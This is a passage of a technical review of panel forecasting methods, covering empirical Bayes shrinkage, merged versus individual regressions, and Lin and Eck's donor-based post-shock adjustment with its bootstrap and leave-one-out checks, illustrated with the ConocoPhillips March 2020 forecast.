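Empirical Bayes methods arrive at a similar mixture from a different starting point. A Bayesian would treat the distribution of coefficients across units as prior knowledge about each unit and revise it in the light of that unit's data. The method is "empirical" because it estimates this distribution from the panel. For a single coefficient, the resulting estimate gives the unit's own estimate a weight of

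$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s/T},$$

and gives the rest to the simple average of all units' estimates. In the example, the weight is $9/14=0.64$. This is lower than 0.68 because the new unit is also one of the eleven units in the average. Adding its share there, $0.36/11=0.03$, gives exactly the best weight. The two methods agree whenever all units have equally precise estimates.

When there are several coefficients, the weight is a matrix, so the estimate can rely on the unit's own data for a precisely estimated coefficient and on the other units for an imprecise one. These weights don't depend on the predictors' values in the forecast period, whereas weights for combining forecasts do.

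The forecaster has to estimate $\tau^2$. The empirical Bayes method that Pesaran and colleagues use estimates it by the spread of the individual estimates, which also includes sampling error. In the example, this spread averages 14, although $\tau^2$ is 9. The unit's own estimate then gets a total weight of 0.76, and the risk rises from 3.4 to 3.5. With many units, the weight on a unit's own estimate cannot fall below one half, even if all units are identical.

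Their estimate of $\Delta$ has the same problem, because it uses the squared gap between each unit's individual and merged forecasts. They state that it converges to the true value for a fixed $T$ when the predictors are strictly exogenous, but they seem to overlook a sampling-error term of order $1/T$ in their derivation. Both methods therefore borrow somewhat less from other units than is ideal. This makes forecasts less accurate when units are alike but limits the harm from borrowing when they differ.

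### What the simulations found

Pesaran and colleagues tested the methods on simulated panels of 100 units with 20, 50 or 100 periods, using 10,000 replications. Each outcome depended on a constant, the previous outcome and one other variable. In one setting, the units differed only in their constants. In two others, their slopes also differed, moderately in one and strongly in the other. The simulations also varied whether a unit's coefficients were related to its predictors, and whether the predictors in the forecast period were at their means or one standard deviation away.

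The table shows average squared errors divided by those from individual regressions. The predictors are one standard deviation from their means, and the coefficient on the other variable is unrelated to that variable.

| Differences between units | Periods | Merged | Empirical Bayes | Mixture, common weight | Mixture, unit-specific weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants only | 20 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
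| Constants only | 100 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Moderate, slopes too | 20 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Moderate, slopes too | 100 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Strong, slopes too | 20 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Strong, slopes too | 100 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The merged regression improves most on the individual forecasts when histories are short and units are similar, but it is much less accurate than they are when histories are long and units differ. With moderate differences, the break-even point lies between 20 and 50 periods, since the ratio at 50 is 1.16. The empirical Bayes forecasts were never less accurate on average than the individual ones. Relating the coefficients to the predictors changed little; in the last row, for instance, the merged ratio rose from 1.57 to 1.60.

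The merged regression did much better when the predictors were at their means. Even with strong differences between units, its ratio was 0.82 with 20 periods and 0.99 with 100. This is probably because a unit's last outcome already indicates its usual level, so an error in the slopes matters less when the unit is at that level. Shocks often move the predictors too, so the less favourable results in the table are more relevant to post-shock forecasts.

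### House prices and consumer prices

Pesaran and colleagues then applied the methods to two panels of real data, each time fitting the regressions to the latest 60 observations. The first panel contains quarterly changes in inflation-adjusted house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas. They predicted each area's next change from its own last change and from the average changes nearby, in its region and in the whole country, making 128 forecasts per area from 1991 to 2023. The second panel contains monthly inflation for 187 components of the US consumer price index, with up to 599 forecasts per component between 1973 and 2022.

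| Panel and method | Average squared error relative to individual | Share of units where it beats individual | Share of units where it is the worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, merged | 0.92 | 61% | 16% |
| House prices, empirical Bayes | 0.90 | 94% | 0.3% |
| House prices, mixture with common weight | 0.92 | 94% | 0% |
| Consumer prices, merged | 0.88 | 44% | 40% |
| Consumer prices, empirical Bayes | 0.89 | 98% | 0% |
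| Consumer prices, mixture with common weight | 0.93 | 73% | 0% |

For house prices, the merged regression cut the average squared error by 8 per cent, as much as the mixture did. But it made the forecasts worse for nearly four areas in ten, compared with about one in sixteen for the mixture. When predicted growth was close to an area's average, the merged regression's squared error was 16 per cent higher than the individual regressions'. The individual regressions were the worst of the eight methods for 57 per cent of areas.

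The consumer-price results show even more clearly how an average can mislead. The merged regression had a slightly lower average squared error than empirical Bayes, yet it was less accurate than the individual regression for most components. Its gains on the rest must have been larger than its losses, which is possible because a few volatile components can dominate an average of squared errors. In separate tests on each component, the merged regression was significantly better than the individual one for 35 components and significantly worse for 60. Empirical Bayes was significantly better than the individual regression for 134 and significantly worse for none.

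A forecaster responsible for one component has a strong reason to prefer empirical Bayes here, because the forecaster can't easily know in advance whether merging will harm that component. Someone who cares only about total squared error across all components has little reason to prefer it.

*Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) proposes a method that finds such groups by sorting units by the difference between two forecasts' losses, then tests each group separately. One example is choosing between merged and individual regressions when the units belong to two hidden groups with different slopes.

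### An earlier comparison

In *Optimal Forecasting with Heterogeneous Panels*, Trapani and Urga (2009) asked why merged regressions often forecast best in applied work even when tests rejected equal coefficients. They simulated panels of 10 to 50 units and 5 to 50 periods and compared 28 estimators: 18 that merge the data, 5 based on separate regressions, and 5 that shrink individual estimates towards a common value. A parameter $H$ set how much the units differed. It is the standard deviation across units of both the constant and the coefficient on the outside variable.

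With $H$ at 0.1 or 0.5, the merged estimators forecast best, though not by much. With $H$ at 0.9, the shrinkage estimators were clearly better. In panels of 20 units and 10 periods with little dependence between units, the best merged estimator had a relative forecast error of 0.44 at the lowest $H$ and 0.87 at the highest. The best shrinkage estimator had errors of 0.46 and 0.43. The merged class had the most candidates, so comparing only the best estimator of each class favours it. Its poor performance at high $H$ is more convincing as a result.

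Trapani and Urga also calculated $H$ for the data in four earlier studies and found values from 0.18 to 0.43, which would explain why merging had so often produced better forecasts. They calculated $H$ from the gap between the largest and smallest estimated coefficients. Because that gap includes sampling error, the true differences were probably even smaller, which strengthens their explanation.

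They conclude that the number of periods matters little for the ranking. This conflicts with the condition $\tau^2+V<s/T$ and with the later simulations by Pesaran and colleagues. One probable reason is that, for most of the panel lengths they tried, $H$ values of 0.1 and 0.9 are far from the break-even point, on opposite sides. Their results for separate regressions depend heavily on length. At the highest $H$, the best of these regressions had an error of 0.48 with 10 periods and 0.38 with 20, almost equal to that of the best shrinkage estimator in the longer panels. With only five periods, separate regressions were useless. Shrinkage, which starts from those regressions, also failed when the units were strongly dependent on one another.

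### Forecasts for units left out of the estimation

All the units in these comparisons were also in the estimation sample. For example, the merged regression for house prices in one city used that city's own history along with those of the other 361 cities. The results therefore apply to units with their own data, and do not show how well the same coefficients would forecast a city that contributed none. *Model fit vs prediction performance* (2025) makes this distinction for models of individual choices. A forecast for someone whose choices nobody has observed can use only that person's characteristics and the distribution of tastes in the population.

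Some recent studies do leave out whole units. In *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict the prices of bonds that investors can exchange for shares. For each of ten bonds, they trained a network only on the other bonds and used it to forecast the omitted one. The squared error was 1.3 per cent lower than that of a forecast of no change, and the network did better for six of the ten bonds. This is weak evidence of a gain over the no-change forecast, with a p-value of 0.09. They did not compare these forecasts with those of a model fitted to the omitted bond.

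For 79 of the 90 bonds in the training data, the merged network had a lower error than the bond's own network, but the difference in overall error was only 0.15 per cent and not statistically significant. Overall, neither approach beat a forecast of no change. For consumer prices, by contrast, merging improved average accuracy but didn't improve the forecasts for most of the individual series.

Hydrologists face the same problem when they forecast the flow of rivers without gauges. *EvoBench* (2026) divides river basins into six groups of similar basins and leaves out one group at a time. It scores forecasts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. All the data-driven models scored much lower on the left-out basins than on basins with data. Two of them dropped by about 0.25 and fell below a conventional hydrological model, which scored 0.42.

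The ranking of the models also changed. When the basins were in the training data, a standard recurrent neural network outperformed EA-LSTM, a variant that makes special use of a basin's fixed characteristics. For omitted basins, EA-LSTM was the best data-driven model, with a score of 0.53, because its score fell by only 0.11 while the standard network's fell by 0.19. A forecaster who chose a model by its accuracy on the donors would have chosen a less accurate one for a new basin.

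Leaving out a whole group of similar basins is a severe test, because it removes the most suitable donors along with the new unit's own data. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both the loss of local data and bias from unsuitable donors. *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025) uses a design that can isolate the effect of distant donors. It forecasts the same 17 omitted basins from about 15 donors each time, chosen either from a single region or at random from all regions.

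Hydrologists can also combine the two sources within one model. *Fine Flood Forecasts* (2025) describes a network trained on 6,375 basins and then on local records. The further training moves the merged model towards the new unit's own data, as a mixture would, but the amount of training replaces an explicit weight.

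## Checking the conditions before the outcome is known

The risk reduction depends on $\mu$, $V$ and the bias of the donor average, which a forecaster can usually estimate only from the donors. Lin and Eck propose two checks that do not need the new unit's outcome: a bootstrap, which estimates $V$ by simulation, and a leave-one-out check, which forecasts each donor from the others. These checks can test the variance condition, but not whether the new unit resembles the donors.

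### Two bootstraps

A bootstrap imitates repeated sampling by drawing artificial data from the real data. Lin and Eck fit each donor's regression and keep its coefficients and residuals. They build an artificial history for the donor by starting from its first value, applying the estimated coefficients period by period, and adding a randomly chosen residual each time. They refit the regression to this history to get a new estimate of the donor's effect, then average the new estimates across donors. In their simulations, they repeat this 200 times and estimate $V$ by the variance of the 200 averages.

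One version keeps the donor pool fixed, while the other also draws a new pool in every round. If there are five donors, it draws five with replacement, so one donor may appear twice and another not at all.

The fixed-donor bootstrap measures how much the average would change if the same episodes happened again with different noise, which is only the sampling part of $V$, $k\sigma^2/n$. Resampling the donors also captures how much the average would change with other episodes of the same kind, and the risk formula requires both parts. In the running example, with $\tau^2 = 9$, $k\sigma^2 = 5$ and ten donors, the true $V$ is 1.4, but the fixed-donor bootstrap gives about 0.5.

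Resampling the donors has a fault of its own, because it counts part of the noise twice. The spread of the donor estimates already includes their sampling error, and the artificial residuals add it again. On average the procedure therefore gives about

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\frac{n-1}{n}\big(\tau^2+k\sigma^2\big)+k\sigma^2\Big],$$

which is 1.76 in the example. If sampling noise accounts for nearly all of the variance, the estimate is almost twice the true $V$.

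For a simple average, the forecaster can avoid both problems by dividing the sample variance of the donor estimates by $n$, which needs no simulation. A bootstrap is more useful when the weights depend on noisy data, but Lin and Eck warn that resampling donors can fail if some weights are exactly zero, as they were for three of the five ConocoPhillips episodes.

They also warn against bootstrapping residuals when a regression has many coefficients relative to its observations. Least-squares residuals are smaller than the true noise because the coefficients partly fit the noise. With 31 observations and seven coefficients, their mean square is about three quarters of the noise variance, so the artificial histories vary too little unless the forecaster rescales the residuals.

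### A rule that favours adjustment

Lin and Eck put the estimates into the formula for the risk reduction and recommend adjusting if the result is positive. When all units have the same expected effect, this plug-in rule for the simple average is

$$\hat\alpha^2-\hat V>0 .$$

The rule is biased towards adjusting. The mean of $\hat\alpha^2$ is $\mu^2+V$, so if $\hat V$ is correct on average,

$$E(\hat\alpha^2-\hat V)=\mu^2+V-V=\mu^2 ,$$

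although the true risk reduction is $\mu^2-V$. Subtracting $\hat V$ once only removes the excess in $\hat\alpha^2$, and the cost of using a noisy average is still missing. The table shows the consequences in the running example, where $\mu=2$.

| Donors | True risk reduction | Average plug-in estimate, $V$ from the spread | Average plug-in estimate, $V$ from the fixed-donor bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
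| 2 | −3.0 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

The average estimate is the same for every pool size when $V$ comes from the spread, but with the fixed-donor bootstrap it is highest for the smallest pool, where adjusting does the most harm.

Subtracting $\hat V$ twice corrects the bias, because $\hat\alpha^2-2\hat V$ has expectation $\mu^2-V$. The corrected rule is to adjust when $t^2>2$, where $t=\hat\alpha/\sqrt{\hat V}$. This means the donor average must be more than 1.41 standard errors from zero, compared with one standard error under the plug-in rule.

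When the expected effect depends on a unit's characteristics, Lin and Eck use the similarity-weighted average $\hat\alpha_w$ as their estimate of $\mu$. Their estimated risk reduction for the simple average is then

$$\hat\alpha_w^2-\hat V-(\hat\alpha-\hat\alpha_w)^2 = 2\hat\alpha\hat\alpha_w-\hat\alpha^2-\hat V .$$

This estimate is also too high by $V$. For independent and equally noisy donors, the covariance between the simple average and any fixed weighted average is $V$, because the weights sum to one. The term $2\hat\alpha\hat\alpha_w$ therefore adds $2V$ to the expectation, and the last two terms each subtract $V$. These contributions cancel, so the estimate does not correct for the variance of the average. For the similarity-weighted average, the excess is that average's own variance, which is larger than $V$.

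The donor-resampling bootstrap partly hides the flaw. It estimates $V$ at nearly twice its true value when sampling noise dominates, which happens to be about what the correction requires. But the bootstrap provides almost no correction when the true effects differ widely, which is when a forecaster most needs the check.

### Testing for a lower mean squared error

Econometricians studied this decision long before anyone applied it to donors. In 1968, Toro-Vizcarrondo and Wallace proposed a test for linear restrictions on regression coefficients, such as setting a coefficient to zero. *Weaker MSE criteria and tests for linear restrictions in regression models* (1977) describes it as a test of whether the restricted estimator has lower mean squared error than the unrestricted one. A false restriction can be worth imposing if it removes more variance than it adds in squared bias.

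The unadjusted forecast imposes the restriction $\mu=0$, which lowers the risk whenever $\mu^2<V$. The null hypothesis of an ordinary $t$-test is $\mu=0$, not $\mu^2<V$. In *Weaker Criteria and Tests for Linear Restrictions in Regression*, Wallace (1972) objects that the standard test does not capture the trade-off between bias and variance.

The null hypothesis of the mean-squared-error test is $\mu^2\le V$. At its boundary, the expected effect is one standard error from zero, so rejection requires a larger $t$ than in an ordinary test. At the 5 per cent level with $V$ known, the critical value is about 2.65 instead of 1.96. With five donors and $V$ estimated from their spread, the critical value is about 3.9.

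*Operational Techniques and Tables for Making Weak MSE Tests for Restrictions* (Goodnight and Wallace, 1972) gives critical values for these tests at the 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent levels. It sets the noncentrality, which measures the distance from the restriction, to half the number of restrictions. For one restriction, this is the break-even point, $\mu^2/(2V)=1/2$. *Wallace's Weak Mean Square Error Criterion for Testing Linear Restrictions in Regression* (Yancey, Judge and Bock, 1973) derives sharper sufficient conditions for a related criterion, but with only one effect to estimate, all these criteria reduce to $\mu^2<V$.

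If adjusting would leave forecast risk unchanged, a forecaster following the plug-in rule would adjust about 52 per cent of the time, which is the rule's level as a test. Under the corrected rule, the forecaster would adjust about 35 per cent of the time.

A stricter rule does not always give better forecasts. The next table compares the rules when the donor average is normally distributed and $V$ is known. Each entry is the mean squared error around $\mu$, as a multiple of $V$. The last column repeats the estimated fraction $\hat c$ from the section on the variance condition.

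| Expected effect in standard errors, $\lvert\mu\rvert/\sqrt V$ | Always adjust | Adjust if $\lvert t\rvert>1$ | Adjust if $\lvert t\rvert>1.41$ | Adjust if the 5% test rejects | Add the fraction $\hat c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.24 | 1.64 | 3.43 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.27 | 3.76 | 1.24 |

The corrected rule estimates the gain without bias, but it is a poor way to choose between adding the full adjustment and adding none. It does better than the plug-in rule when the expected effect is close to zero and worse when the expected effect is one standard error or more, because rejecting a large, useful adjustment increases forecast error more than accepting a small, useless one. The 5 per cent test is even worse for moderate effects. Adding the fraction $\hat c$ of the adjustment does better than the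 corrected rule in every row, so a forecaster should report $\hat\alpha^2-2\hat V$ as the expected gain but add only the fraction $\hat c$.

A preliminary-test estimator is a procedure that chooses an estimate based on the result of a test. Statisticians have studied such procedures since Bancroft's work in the 1940s. Cohen showed in 1965 that, under certain assumptions, some other estimator is always at least as good and sometimes better.

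### Forecasting each donor from the others

In the leave-one-out check, Lin and Eck set one donor aside and treat it as the new unit. They apply the bootstrap and the plug-in rule to the remaining donors and record whether the rule recommends adjusting. The omitted donor's outcome is known, so they can check whether the adjustment would have helped. They repeat this for every donor, or for five or ten random donors if the pool is large, and report the share of correct recommendations. They consider the rule better than guessing if that share is above one half.

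Leaving out each donor in turn accounts for the omitted donor's own deviation from the expected effect and its own noise, both of which the new unit will also have. A bootstrap describes only how much the donor average varies. This individual deviation and noise also make the share of correct recommendations hard to interpret. In the running example with ten donors, adjusting lowers the risk by 2.6, but it brings the forecast closer to the outcome for only about 58 per cent of normally distributed units. A forecaster who rightly recommended adjusting every time would therefore be counted as correct only about 58 per cent of the time.

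Averaging squared errors is more informative than counting successes. If each donor's sample ends with its shock, the unadjusted forecast misses the outcome by exactly $\hat\alpha_i$. The adjusted forecast misses it by the difference between $\hat\alpha_i$ and the average of the other donors, which equals $\frac{n}{n-1}(\hat\alpha_i-\hat\alpha)$. Let $s^2$ be the sample variance of the estimates, so that $\hat V=s^2/n$. The mean squared errors are then

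$$\text{unadjusted: }\ \hat\alpha^2+\frac{n-1}{n}s^2,\qquad \text{adjusted: }\ \frac{n}{n-1}s^2 ,$$

and their difference is

$$\hat\alpha^2-\Big(2+\frac{1}{n-1}\Big)\hat V .$$

The leave-one-out comparison thus subtracts $\hat V$ slightly more than twice, which automatically corrects the flaw in the plug-in rule. Its expectation is $\mu^2-(\tau^2+k\sigma^2)/(n-1)$, the risk reduction from a pool with one donor fewer. In small pools it therefore understates the reduction a little on average, because the actual forecast will use all $n$ donors.

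The check treats the new unit as one more donor. Lin and Eck say their leave-one-out estimate is nearly unbiased only if all the series, including the new unit, are mutually independent. In the earlier example of ten donors from one crisis, whose effects have a correlation of 0.5, the squared-error version would show an average gain of 7.4 because each omitted donor shares the crisis with the donors used to forecast it. But for a new unit from outside that crisis, the adjustment raises the risk by 1.45.

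Leaving out one whole crisis at a time would reveal some of this dependence, if the pool covers several crises. No such check can detect a characteristic that all the donors share and the new unit lacks.

### What the simulations tested

Lin and Eck tested their checks in the simulations described earlier, which used 5 to 25 donors, 30 replications per setting, and noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 in each series. A second set used ten donors and varied both $\sigma$, from 5 to 100, and the spread of the effects. Each leave-one-out check used five randomly chosen donors. The table gives results for the simple average when the bootstrap resampled the donors.

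| Standard deviation of effects | $\sigma$ | Donors | Mean miss, unadjusted | Mean miss, adjusted | Runs in which the rule recommended adjusting | Leave-one-out share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 53.2 | 15.9 | 100% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 47.8 | 14.8 | 100% | 0.93 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 61.7 | 46.0 | 83% | 0.59 |
| 50 | 10 | 25 | 62.6 | 48.8 | 97% | 0.64 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 70% | 0.53 |
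| 100 | 10 | 25 | 103.4 | 97.8 | 83% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 130.5 | 135.2 | 47% | 0.51 |

The check is nearly always right when effects vary little, but its accuracy is close to chance when they vary a great deal. Lin and Eck attribute the low accuracy to an unreliable decision rule, but much of the decline comes from the way they score the check. If the effects and noise are roughly normal, their design implies that a forecaster who always adjusted would score about 0.92 in the second row of the table and 0.52 in the fifth, close to the reported shares of 0.93 and 0.53. The reported shares therefore mainly reflect how often adjustment helps an individual unit.

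The simulations also could not show whether the rule prevents harmful adjustments of this kind. The expected effect averaged 52 in every setting, and the design implies that $V$ for the simple average was always below $\mu^2$, though only narrowly in the noisiest cases. Always recommending adjustment would therefore have been correct in every setting. A proper test would include settings where the expected effect is zero or close to it.

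There is some evidence of the flaw for similarity weights. With ten donors and a standard deviation of 100, the similarity-weighted forecast missed by more on average than the unadjusted one, yet the rule recommended it in 28 of 30 runs. Lin and Eck say the rule accepts these weights too easily because it has no term for squared bias, which they left out by assuming that the weighted average is unbiased. The plug-in flaw also contributes, because it is larger when the weights are unequal.

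In the last row of the table, where the regressions are very noisy, the adjusted forecasts were slightly worse on average than the unadjusted ones. The formula still predicts a gain from adjusting, because with $\sigma=100$ and ten donors, $V$ is probably between 1,000 and 1,500, while $\mu^2$ is about 2,700. That gain is small relative to the total risk, since noise alone adds at least 10,000 to the risk of either forecast. The two mean misses differ by only 4.7, and their standard errors are about 20. The rule recommended adjusting in fewer than half of these runs, perhaps partly because the donor-resampling bootstrap nearly doubles the estimate of $V$ when sampling noise dominates.

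Thirty replications are enough to establish the large improvements but not to measure the small ones. In the second row the mean miss falls by 33, and the standard errors of the two means are 2.9 and 1.7, so the improvement is about seven standard errors even if the two are added together, the most cautious way to combine them. In the fifth row the expected improvement is only about 3, and detecting it reliably would take well over a thousand replications. Lin and Eck forecast each simulated unit both ways but give a standard error only for each mean. A standard error for the difference would have made the comparison more precise.

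The same caution applies to their comparison of the two bootstraps. They report statistical evidence that resampling donors works better with ten donors and little variation in effects, where the leave-one-out shares were 0.91 and 0.86. Each share has a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference is only a little larger than its standard error. The two sets of runs also used different simulated data, as the different mean misses of the unadjusted forecasts show. They also tried a double bootstrap, which gives an interval for the estimated risk reduction, and reached similar conclusions.

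One of their calculations understates how often adjustment helps. For five donors and a standard deviation of 50, they multiply the share of runs in which the rule recommended adjusting, 0.83, by the share of correct recommendations, 0.59, and get a probability of 0.49 that adjustment lowers the risk. This leaves out the runs in which the rule wrongly recommended against adjusting. If the rule is equally accurate whether it recommends adjusting or not, as they assume, those runs add $0.17\times0.41=0.07$, which raises the probability to 0.56.

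### The ConocoPhillips forecast

On the weekend before Monday, 9 March 2020, Russia and OPEC, the oil exporters' group, began a struggle over the oil price, and several US states declared emergencies because of the coronavirus. The table shows the leave-one-out check for the five donor estimates, in dollars per share. The check treats each estimate as the error of an unadjusted forecast.

| Omitted episode | Estimated effect | Average of the other four | Miss without adjustment | Miss with adjustment |
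|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns, March 2008 | −0.92 | −5.86 | 0.92 | 4.94 |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, September 2008 | −7.06 | −4.33 | 7.06 | 2.74 |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | −5.78 | −4.65 | 5.78 | 1.13 |
| Washington Mutual, September 2008 | −6.40 | −4.49 | 6.40 | 1.90 |
| OPEC, November 2014 | −4.21 | −5.04 | 4.21 | 0.83 |

Adjusting would have helped in four of the five cases and would have cut the mean squared error by 21.0, from 28.5 to 7.5. The average is −4.87 and its estimated variance is 1.2, so the corrected formula, $\hat\alpha^2-2\hat V$, gives a reduction of $23.7-2.4=21.3$. The plug-in estimate, using the variance of 0.42 from the fixed-donor bootstrap, is 23.3. The choice of method hardly matters here because the average is about 4.5 standard errors from zero, enough to pass even the 5 per cent test for five donors.

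The evidence is weaker if the three episodes from September 2008 count as one donor. The average of the three remaining values is −3.85 dollars with an estimated variance of 2.5, so it is 2.4 standard errors from zero. That still satisfies the corrected rule but no longer passes the 5 per cent test. Forecasting the three September episodes from only the other two gives misses of between 3.2 and 4.5 dollars, which are also smaller than those with no adjustment.

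Given the information available that Sunday, adjusting the forecast was the better choice if the coming shock was comparable to the earlier ones. The August 2020 preprint reports that the unadjusted forecast was 9.87 dollars too high and that adjusting it by the simple average reduced the error to 5.32 dollars. The error was 5.39 dollars with similarity weights and 5.81 dollars with inverse-variance weights.

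These figures do not quite add up. Subtracting 4.87 dollars from a forecast that is 9.87 too high should leave a miss of 5.00, not 5.32. The other two averages, −4.81 and −4.38, also give misses about 0.33 smaller than those reported. All three adjusted forecasts fit an unadjusted miss of 10.20, so the 9.87 is probably wrong, perhaps because it comes from a slightly different version of the regression. Using 10.20 instead would make the improvement slightly larger. In the later rerun by Wang and Eck, the miss falls by exactly the size of the adjustment.

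The outcome also provides a weak test of whether March 2020 belonged with the donors. If the new unit's regression is as precise as theirs, the gap between its outcome and the donor average has an estimated standard deviation of $\sqrt{6.0+1.2}=2.7$ dollars. The actual gap of 5.32 dollars is about two standard deviations. With so few donors, a gap at least this large would occur about 12 per cent of the time even if all six shocks came from one normal distribution.

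A 95 per cent range for the new effect, calculated beforehand from the donors, would have run from a loss of 12.3 dollars to a gain of 2.6 dollars. The forecaster could therefore be fairly confident that adjusting would lower the expected squared error, but could not be sure that the shares would end up below the unadjusted forecast.

The variant that adds separate supply and demand effects missed by 0.95 dollars with simple averages, 0.41 with similarity weights and 1.46 with inverse-variance weights. These errors are smaller than the method should be expected to produce. If each donor estimate has a variance of 6.0, the sum of one supply estimate and the average of four demand estimates has a variance of 7.5. Adding at least 6.0 for the new unit's own deviation and noise gives a typical error of 3.7 dollars or more. Even if the additive model were right, a miss of 0.95 or less would happen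 only about one time in five.

The leave-one-out check cannot assess the additive model on these data. The pool has only one supply episode, so the supply effect cannot be estimated when that episode is left out, and no donor is classified as having had both kinds of shock. The case for adding the effects therefore rests on the economic argument that both shocks struck at once and their effects did not overlap. *Post-Shock Forecasting Workflow*, a tutorial for the software by Wang and Eck, describes adding the effects as a modelling choice and warns that a closer forecast in one retrospective example does not mean that separate pools will always help.

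One episode can reveal a mistake in the arithmetic or a badly unsuitable donor pool, but it cannot measure forecast risk. The published article by Lin and Eck adds a second example, Apple's share price, but two cases are too few. A more convincing test would apply donor-selection rules, set in advance, to dozens of shocks at different firms.

Forecasters checking their own donor pools will have to do some of the calculations themselves. The software's manual, *Donor-Adjusted Post-Shock Forecasting* (Wang and Eck, 2026), lists functions for weighting donors and producing forecasts but none for the bootstraps or the leave-one-out check. The software does report each donor's estimated effect. For a simple average, those estimates are enough to calculate $\hat V$ and the corrected gain in a spreadsheet and to make a table like the one above.
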